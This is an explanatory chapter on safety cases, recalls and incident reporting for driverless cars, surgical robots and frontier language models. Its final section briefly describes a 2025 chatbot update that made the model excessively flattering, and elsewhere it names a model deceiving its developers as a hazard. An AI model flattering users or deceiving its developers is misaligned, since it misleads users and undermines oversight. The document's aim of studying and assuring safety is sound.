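The altered sign is 9,000 times as likely as low sun to fool the car, but low sun causes about 11 times as many failures because the car encounters it far more often. A company that looked only at how likely each is to fool the car would work on the wrong problem first. Similarly, if attacks on hospital video are rare enough, smoke or bleeding may cause a surgical robot to injure more patients than attacks do, even if the robot fails in every attacked trial.

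The weakness in this argument is the figure for how often attacks occur. The sun's angle and the weather do not depend on how good a car's camera is, so last year's conditions are a fair guide to next year's. Attacks, however, can spread quickly, as jailbreaks do. If people copied a published design for an altered sign, the rate could rise a thousandfold within weeks, and the 9 failures per billion would become 9,000. New defences can also push attackers towards methods that nobody has counted yet.

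Some flaws can also affect a whole fleet at once. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. No criminal was known to have used the flaw, so an estimate based on past attacks would have put the risk at zero.

These objections are strongest for attacks that someone can carry out remotely. An altered sign, by contrast, affects only the cars that pass it, and someone has to put it up in person. Someone who wants to cause a crash could also remove the stop sign, which would endanger human drivers too. For local attacks like these, engineers can try a range of plausible frequencies instead of relying on past figures. In the example above, altered signs would cause as many failures as low sun if about 1 in every 9 million stop signs that cars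 encountered were altered. Engineers can then ask whether that rate is believable and what they would do if it occurred.

A remote attack that has never happened before can affect thousands of machines in an afternoon, so for these attacks the feasibility ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 are more useful than a count of past attacks. If a moderately skilled person could take over the brakes of every car in a fleet, the company should fix the flaw even if nobody has ever tried. It can also limit the damage from flaws it has not found, for example by giving each car its own cryptographic keys, so that an attacker who steals the keys from one car cannot use them to control the others.

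## Making and judging the case for release

Before a company releases a driverless car or surgical robot, it should have a hazard analysis, test results, takeover trials and a list of security flaws. Someone then has to decide whether this evidence justifies release. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can look for mistakes in it.

### A small safety case and its weak points

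A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "these taxis are safe enough to carry passengers in this district". Engineers specify the claim's context, meaning the vehicle, software, place and conditions it covers. They then divide the top claim into sub-claims, attach evidence to each one, and explain why the evidence is sufficient. Many draw the result as a tree with a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation, while others write it as a table.

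Suppose a company wants to run 40 driverless taxis in Altona, a district of Hamburg. Its top claim is that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk to passengers or anyone else. The claim covers version 12 of the software, on mapped streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, at any hour, but not in snow, ice or dense fog. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The taxis avoid crashes that a competent and careful driver would avoid | The software did at least as well as a model driver in all 30 groups of simulated scenarios |
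| They injure people less often than human drivers do | The company's taxis drove 3 million km in Munich without an injury crash, while human drivers there have 2 per million km |
| They stop safely if a part fails | They stopped in all 300 track tests in which engineers disabled a sensor, computer or brake circuit |
| They stay within their operating conditions | Control-room staff check the forecast every hour and recall the taxis before snow, ice or fog |

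The company argues that these four sub-claims cover every serious hazard it has found.

An assessor looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The Munich taxis drove 3 million km without an injury crash, which puts the 95% upper limit on their injury crash rate at about 1 per million km, half the human rate. But those taxis ran version 11, and the update may have changed how they behave around cyclists. Altona also has container lorries travelling to and from the port, which the taxis would rarely have met in Munich. If the engineers built their simulated scenarios from Munich recordings, the evidence for the first sub-claim has the same gap.

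The track tests show that a taxi stops, but not that it stops somewhere safe. A taxi that blocked a fire station's exit would have passed. The weather rule also leaves out flooding. The streets around Altona's fish market flood during storm surges, and still water might look like road on camera. No sub-claim covers a passenger who opens a door into a cyclist's path, so the top claim could be false even if all four sub-claims were true.

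The company could deal with the flooding by keeping its taxis out of those streets during storm-surge warnings. It would then need evidence that the control room receives the warnings and that taxis already there can leave in time. It might start the new software on five taxis instead of 40. If a doubt remains, the company should record it as a residual risk and name the person who accepted it.

Companies often record defeaters badly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that some published ones amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." It proposes a standard card for recording the objection, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the company has responded. In one example, a drone combines radio signals, radar and camera images to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relies on the sensors backing one another up, but combining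 badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse.

Language models can also suggest defeaters. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reviewed a safety case for part of Baidu's Apollo driving software and objected that the test logs might not cover both design and operation. The objection was sensible, but a person still has to read the logs to see whether it is correct.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

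*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new release is ready.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, and checked the protective measures |
| Cybersecurity | How hard it would be to exploit known vulnerabilities, and how much harm would result |
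| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement, and the risk from any it has not passed |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a model driver when another road user starts a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often, and for how long, the car stops improperly, gets stranded or slows traffic |
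| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law in tests and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How the car performs in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug, and whether staff have dealt with it |
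| Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve any risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether the company can detect new dangers in service and respond, if necessary by suspending the service |

Several of these criteria apply to the company's work as well as the car's driving. A car could have an excellent predicted crash rate while its engineers were months behind on addressing known risks, and the risk management criterion should reveal this.

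Waymo's safety case has to justify each criterion with two sub-claims, according to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). One defends the criterion as reasonable, and the other defends the evidence that the car meets it. An assessor might, for example, accept that Waymo's simulator is accurate but argue that doing as well as the model driver is too low a standard. Waymo writes its arguments in tables, with columns for limitations and for counter-arguments it has considered and rejected.

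Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues think nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, so Waymo's senior staff judge the twelve results together, without a formula or a fixed order of priority. One poor result seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. This approach makes it harder for a good average to hide a problem with pedestrians, but it also lets managers explain away a criterion that the car has failed.

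The owner of each assessment method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets before the evaluation began, then decides whether to approve the release. It can also approve a release with limits, such as a maximum mileage, a gradual rollout or no driving in denser fog.

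Favarò and colleagues do not give the numerical targets. They argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. Outsiders therefore know that Waymo counts stranded taxis but not how many it would accept, and they cannot tell whether it has relaxed a target between releases. The journal version, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2026), keeps the twelve criteria and suggests that companies could adapt them for cars that still need a driver.

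Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* reports that the company compares these predictions with its crash data after release. Repeated bad predictions would be a strong reason to distrust the process.

### What outside assessors check

Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. They concluded that the programme met an industry guideline and ISO 15026-2, a standard for arguments such as safety cases. The audit is good evidence that Waymo manages its safety case carefully. However, it covered the process, so it does not show that TÜV SÜD independently judged the taxis safe.

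Authorities that apply UN Regulation 185 will have to go further by assessing the safety case itself, and they can order tests. California now requires a safety case too. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

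These distances are too short to estimate injury risk well. Even if a car completed 50,000 miles without an injury crash, its true rate could be as high as 60 such crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The department therefore must rely much more on the quality of the safety case than on the mileage.

PYMNTS reports that the department can refuse or revoke a permit if the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk. It can also limit a fleet's size, speed, location or operating weather. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), seven kinds of later changes, including new days of operation, require a permit modification and more work on the safety case.

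An official cannot check every test behind a case that may run to thousands of pages, so a practical approach is to trace a few important claims back to the original records. If a company claims its taxis stopped in all 300 fault tests, the official can ask for the recordings and check whether engineers excluded any failed runs.

### The benefit-risk judgement for a surgical robot

Manufacturers of surgical robots usually spread the same work over several documents. The risk management file links each hazard to a protective measure, a test and the remaining risk. A separate clinical evaluation reports patient outcomes. Reviewers use both to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA has asked for something closer to a safety case for some other devices, including infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body.

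Suppose the bowel-stitching robot's maker compares it with stitching by hand. In this invented example, there are 40 leaks per 1,000 patients with the robot and 60 by hand, but the robot's needle injures a blood vessel in three extra patients per 1,000. Reviewers would ask how severe each injury was, whether another treatment could achieve the same benefit, and how many patients took part. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, the expected result would be four leaks with the robot and six by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

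A taxi company cannot make the same trade, because the people at risk are often not the people who benefit. A surgical robot manufacturer can also improve the balance of benefit and risk by narrowing the robot's intended use, for example by excluding emergency patients if the robot harms them more often.

Spreading the argument over several documents can hide contradictions. The risk file might include the assumption that a surgeon notices a frozen video within one second, even though surgeons in the usability trial took three. Each document could still be complete and pass its own review. A safety case would put the assumption next to the evidence, so a reviewer would be more likely to see the conflict.

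### Safety cases for frontier language models

Since 2024, researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many rely on an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not cause a particular harm even if someone tried to use it to do so. For cyberattacks, the developer lists the skills an attacker would need and chooses test tasks that require them. The developer then tries to show that the model fails these tasks even when testers do their best to help it succeed.

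If a developer argues that a model is incapable of causing a particular harm, an assessor could object that the test tasks were harder than a real attack, that the testers gave up too soon, or that an attacker could give the model better tools. The argument also stops working as models improve. Anthropic could hardly claim that Mythos 5.1 is incapable of helping an attacker after it succeeded in nearly all of its browser-attack trials. For such a model, the developer has to argue that its filters, access limits and monitoring will prevent the harm, and those safeguards can fail.

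*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that these proposals use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the engineering. Its main complaint is that developers usually start the safety argument after building the model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one part of the evidence. A frontier developer should likewise explain what it did about dangerous material in the training data, how later training reduced the risk, and what it will monitor after release.

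They also find some of the arguments incomplete. One template places test evidence directly under a claim that the model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Another proposal covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so it would exclude a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of vulnerable people to harm themselves.

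As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that starts with two hazards: a model that deceives its developers and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, they look for controls during development, at release and afterwards. They also want a named person to accept the remaining risk, using the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable". This test is hard to apply here because, as they note, the severity of an existential catastrophe might count as infinite. No precaution would then be too expensive, and developers could not use the test to decide when to stop adding more.

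The usual objection to applying traditional safety cases to AI is that they assume a known system in a known setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that its behaviour changes with prompts, tools and updates. It calls for developers to revise the safety case continually as new results arrive. It also allows comparative arguments, for example that an AI system is no worse than the process it replaces. Such arguments can be useful, but they are weak support if nobody established that the old process was safe.

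Even so, a developer can describe its own training decisions. Companies also build products on the model for narrower settings. The case study by Lee, Zhu and colleagues, for example, is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. The system's owner can say who will use it, what they will use it for, and who will check the result.

### Assuring a language model that drives

A car's setting is much more clearly defined than a chatbot's, even when a similar kind of model controls the car. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, wrote a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives using a camera and can follow instructions in ordinary language. They began with a kind of hazard analysis that car engineers already use. They listed nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and asked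 what would happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction in each.

Yu and colleagues then wrote two reusable argument patterns, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts safe ones. Chatbot developers test for the same two things when they measure harmful replies and over-refusals, but whether a car should obey depends on its surroundings. An instruction to reverse may be safe in an empty car park but deadly when a child is behind the car. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only dangerous events, so Yu and colleagues also listed safe events to show when the car should obey.

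The safety case applies only to a driving simulator, so it does not support using SimLingo on a real road. Yu and colleagues also leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions for later work. An assessor would probably question whether the sub-claims are independent, because the car can reject the instruction to reverse only if it has detected the child. One camera failure could therefore undermine both the claim that the car sees properly and the claim that it refuses dangerous instructions.

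Feakins and colleagues note in their Talk2Drive study that carmakers who buy a model from another company have little access to its technical details, so they have to rely more on choosing a suitable model and monitoring it while the car is running. These carmakers may not know what data the supplier used, and the supplier could change the model after they have tested it. A carmaker can reduce the risk from untested changes by keeping a fixed copy of the model in the car and repeating its tests before installing a new version.

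The carmaker can also add a simpler program that blocks dangerous movements. Suppose the model obeys 1 in 1,000 dangerous instructions, and the blocking program misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous movements. If their failures are independent, only one dangerous instruction in a million gets through. But if half of the model's mistakes happen because the camera missed something, and the blocking program uses the same camera, it would miss those cases too. About 1 in 2,000 dangerous instructions would then get through. The carmaker therefore needs evidence that the model and the blocking program fail for different reasons, for example because the blocking program uses radar.

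### How safety cases fail

The best-known warning about safety cases comes from military aviation. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking fuel reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the defence company QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod.

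The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that a careful safety case could have prevented the disaster. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork, left many hazards unresolved and badly underestimated the danger of a fire in that part of the aircraft. The completed document made matters worse by giving people a reason to think that somebody had checked the aircraft's safety.

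Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to focus attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A new name would not have removed the pressure to find a product safe. An engineer whose job is to show that a product is safe, with a launch date already set, is likely to look for evidence in favour and stop when there is enough.

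Waymo tries to counter this by having people who did not develop or run the tests write its safety case, and by having another internal reviewer check it for bias. This helps, although the writers and the reviewer all work for the company that wants to release the taxis. Favarò and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system.

Even if a company must list defeaters, it can fill the list with minor objections that it can easily answer and leave out the serious ones, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". An assessor can look for signs of this by asking which objections the company rejected and why, and whether any objection ever delayed or restricted a release. Waymo has said that single events have delayed or restricted its releases. An assessor would learn more about Waymo's safety process from the records of those decisions than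 from another audit of its policies.

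## After release: incident reports, software updates and recalls

A safety case is a prediction of how a machine will behave in service. After release, companies and regulators can compare that prediction with what happens, but only if someone reports the failures and checks that each repair works.

### Who has to report what

In the United States, NHTSA collects crash reports under a standing general order issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA calls these reports a primary source of information about possible defects. The FDA runs a similar system for medical devices.

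| Who reports | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ADS companies | Serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sends someone to hospital | 5 calendar days after learning of it |
| ADS companies | Other crashes covered by the order | Monthly |
| Makers of Level 2 cars | Serious crash | 5 calendar days |
| Device manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action |
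| Hospitals | Death (to the FDA and the manufacturer) or serious injury (to the manufacturer) | 10 working days |

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

Under the 2025 amendment, manufacturers no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 car if the only serious consequence is that the car needs towing. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the government should have dealt with under-reporting instead.

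Once the UN rules take effect, in-service monitoring will cover safety-relevant events in general, so driving outside the operational design domain could count as one even without a collision. Manufacturers will have to report serious events promptly and send authorities regular summaries.

### Why a count of incidents is not a risk

The number of incident reports can rise because a machine has become more dangerous, because people are using it more, or because they are more likely to report problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling these explanations apart requires knowing how much people use the machine and what share of incidents they report.

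Driverless car incidents are among the easier ones to track, because California requires companies that test the cars to report collisions and also records their mileage. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with a public database of AI incidents based on news stories. The database held only 75 incidents involving automated vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, and incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in it. A researcher who relied on it would miss most minor crashes and learn about many others months late.

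Mandatory reports have errors too. NHTSA says companies have sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse. A company may also file several versions of a report as it learns more, so anyone who counts every version will count some crashes more than once.

NHTSA's order also covers only crashes. If a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing but hits no one, the company does not have to file a crash report.

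### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, according to NHTSA, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation the next month, citing media reports in its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

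| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of its fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first pass that the company later links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
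| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. No part had broken, and the older feature had not caused this behaviour before. The danger came from combining that feature with the new predictions, which is the kind of problem STPA is designed to find.

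Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions. When it announced the recall, it said its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The school district in Austin disagreed. It had cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could count violations without relying on Waymo. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports five violations between 5 November, when Waymo told the district the updates were in place, and 20 November. Some of those cars may not have had the fix, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. But this delay cannot explain the violations in December and January, which helped bring the district's total to 24.

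In the January case, the car stopped correctly. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus during that stop. Even if the software fix worked as intended, it would not have prevented the Waymo from passing the bus.

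NHTSA opened a new query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

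Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The period before the fix was complete lasted only about two months, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were 100 incidents, with 40 in those two months and 60 in the following nine months of school. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 20 to about 7. The fix would have helped considerably but still been inadequate. Outsiders cannot do this calculation because the actual total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

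Waymo's figure also has limitations. A car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. NHTSA had not announced a finding by mid-November. If it decides the fix was inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

### What test would have shown that the fix worked?

The recall report mentions "successful validation" before Waymo installed the fix, but does not describe the tests. A reasonable first step would be to replay every known pass with the new software and check that the car stays stopped. Engineers would then vary the scenes in simulation. The bus might wait for two minutes instead of twenty seconds, an ambulance might come up behind the taxi, or other drivers might pass the bus as they did in Austin. These variations matter because the defect arose when the software had to choose between waiting and getting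 out of the way.

Those tests would cover the known defect but not the remote assistant. Waymo could test the whole system by including school buses in hidden tests of its assistants. It could also change the software so that one person's "No" is not enough to send the car past something it has identified as a stopped school bus.

In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour session with two of its cars. Waymo later told The Independent that it had worked with the district to collect data on light patterns and conditions, so the session may not have been meant as a pass-or-fail test. It would have been a weak test anyway, because even if each car had met a bus every three minutes, there would have been only 160 trials. With no failures in 160 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.9%. A fleet that met 300 stopped buses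 each school day could stay below that limit and still pass five of them illegally every day. According to the district, there were two or three more violations after the session.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters with stopped buses without a failure. It would have to get most of these from simulation and recordings, then check the result on the road. Waymo could use its own logs to count the stopped buses its cars met, and the cameras on the buses to get an independent count of violations.

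Waymo also had to choose whether to keep driving near school buses while it collected that evidence. The Austin district asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and Waymo refused. One argument for Waymo is that human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and some passengers would have travelled with a human driver if they hadn't taken a Waymo. But comparing Waymo's 24 passes with those 7,000 doesn't show which drivers are safer unless we know how often each group met a stopped bus. Waymo had also identified a specific defect and could have kept its cars away from the situation that triggered it.

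### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted its service after its cars drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered planned roadworks. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

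Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged the recall on 17 June and listed the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun installing new software the day before. Waymo started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

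The May events suggest that the first repair did not prepare the car for closures it had no information about. A test with planned closures would show whether the car used its information about them, but not whether it could recognise a line of cones by itself. To test the June fix, engineers would need trials in which the car has no information about the closure and the line of cones has gaps. They should also put debris in the open lane, since the software had ranked other hazards above the roadworks.

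They would also need harmless cases. The new software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, so a few cones stored on the hard shoulder could make it brake on a fast road with a lorry behind it. This is the driving equivalent of a chatbot refusing a harmless request. The recall report includes no test results for either kind of case.

### Injuries during robotic surgery

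The FDA puts device reports into a public database long known as MAUDE. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Homa Alemzadeh, Nancy Leveson (the developer of STPA) and colleagues analysed the 10,624 reports on robotic surgery they found there from 2000 to 2013.

| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Device malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |

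The malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients, electrical sparks, and instruments moving unintentionally. In about a tenth of all the events, the surgical team had to interrupt the operation to restart the robot, switch to another technique or reschedule.

Alemzadeh and colleagues also had estimates of the number of robotic operations, so they could calculate rates. Reported injuries and deaths had stayed fairly steady since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Rates were higher in complex fields such as heart surgery than in gynaecology and urology. Heart surgery patients and operations are riskier to begin with, so the higher rate does not mean the robot works worse there.

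The true rate of harm could be well above 83 per 100,000 because hospitals do not report everything. Many reports are also too brief to show whether the robot, the surgeon or the patient's illness was responsible. The study stops in 2013, and nearly all the robots it covers copied a surgeon's movements, so it is poor evidence about software that performs a surgical step by itself.

Newer counts are larger but no easier to interpret. NBC News reported in 2018 that the FDA had received more than 20,000 reports about the da Vinci in ten years, but surgeons also came to use it far more often over that period. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined recalls of all kinds of medical AI. Of 950 devices the FDA had authorised, 60 had been involved in 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls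 may mean that testing before release missed faults, but may also mean that manufacturers were watching new products closely.

### TruDi

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery, which takes place close to the brain, the eyes and major arteries. Its manufacturer, Acclarent, added machine-learning software in 2021.

In February 2026 Reuters examined what followed, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them in operations where TruDi had allegedly shown an instrument in the wrong place.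 One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, and two allegedly had strokes after damage to an artery.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that TruDi was in use during operations in which something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused the injuries.

The increase from eight reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, although Integra is right that the reports do not establish a cause. Reuters also described them as unconfirmed and said the role of the AI was unclear. An investigator would first need the number of operations in each period, because if surgeons had used TruDi twelve times as often after the change, the rate of reports would be about the same as before.

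Engineers could next measure the position error directly by placing an instrument at known points in a model skull and comparing the old and new software on the same scans. They could then check recordings from the operations in which patients were hurt to see whether the new feature was on and whether the displayed position was wrong. A model skull would not reproduce every problem, since a tracking sensor can shift on a real patient. But if only the new software showed the instrument in the wrong place, Integra's stance would be much harder to defend.

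### How companies control updates

Waymo's school bus defect came from an update, as new faults often do. Engineers guard against this with regression tests, which repeat old tests on new software to check that it can still do what the old version did. These tests catch a fault only if they include the situation that triggers it. The August release might have predicted other drivers' movements more accurately than the previous one and passed every test of that ability, while making the car worse at waiting for a school bus. Engineers therefore have to test how the whole car behaves, even when they have changed only one component.

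Under UN Regulation No. 156, manufacturers must have a system for managing software updates. Before each update, they decide whether it affects anything an authority approved, and if it does, they must go back to the authority. American federal law has no such step, so a company can update its cars at any time. If the update corrects a safety defect, the company must also file a recall, even when every car already has the new software.

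*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports Waymo's argument that the recall process does not suit software that improves continually. The word "recall" is misleading when nobody has to bring a car back, but the recall filing put the cause of the school bus defect and the date of the fix on public record. NHTSA used that date to determine that most of the incidents happened after the fix.

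Makers of medical devices that use AI can avoid a new application for some updates if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. It has three parts:

- a description of each change the company expects to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and installing the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand
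- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another

Suppose the company that makes the bowel-stitching robot has a plan under which it can retrain the software that finds the edge of the bowel. The company adds images from ten more hospitals, including some with smoke in view. The plan requires the new version to place the edge within 1 mm in at least 99% of test images and to do no worse than the old version in any patient group. If the new version passes, the company can install it. If it reaches only 98%, the company cannot release it under the plan, even if surgeons prefer it.

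Letting the robot choose the stitching line would fall outside that plan, because the surgeon would no longer make that decision. Using the robot on blood vessels would also fall outside it, because that changes the intended use. The company would need a new application for either change, however well the software performed in the company's own tests.

As part of the plan, the company should test each version on new images it has held back, as with driving scenarios. It should also check where the needle goes, since software that finds the edge more accurately but takes half a second longer could make the stitching worse.

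### Updates and incident reports for chatbots

Chatbot developers replace their models much more often. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 less than three months after releasing Fable 5.1. Developers can also update a system prompt or a filter without changing the model, and the update reaches every user almost at once.

Chatbot developers can make repairs very quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable, including when users expressed doubts or angry impulses. Two days later, the company changed the system prompt to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A hospital could not replace a surgical robot's software that quickly without skipping checks that protect patients.

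The episode also resembles the school bus defect. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among those it used to decide on the release. It said afterwards that it would add one.

By late 2026, some developers of the most capable models had a legal duty to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice suggests a first report within 10 days if a model may have contributed to a death. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a limit of 72 hours.

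These reporting duties leave out most of the failures that red-teamers look for. California's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control, so a case in which a chatbot encouraged one user to self-harm would not normally qualify. By contrast, a driverless taxi company must report within five days if its car puts one person in hospital.
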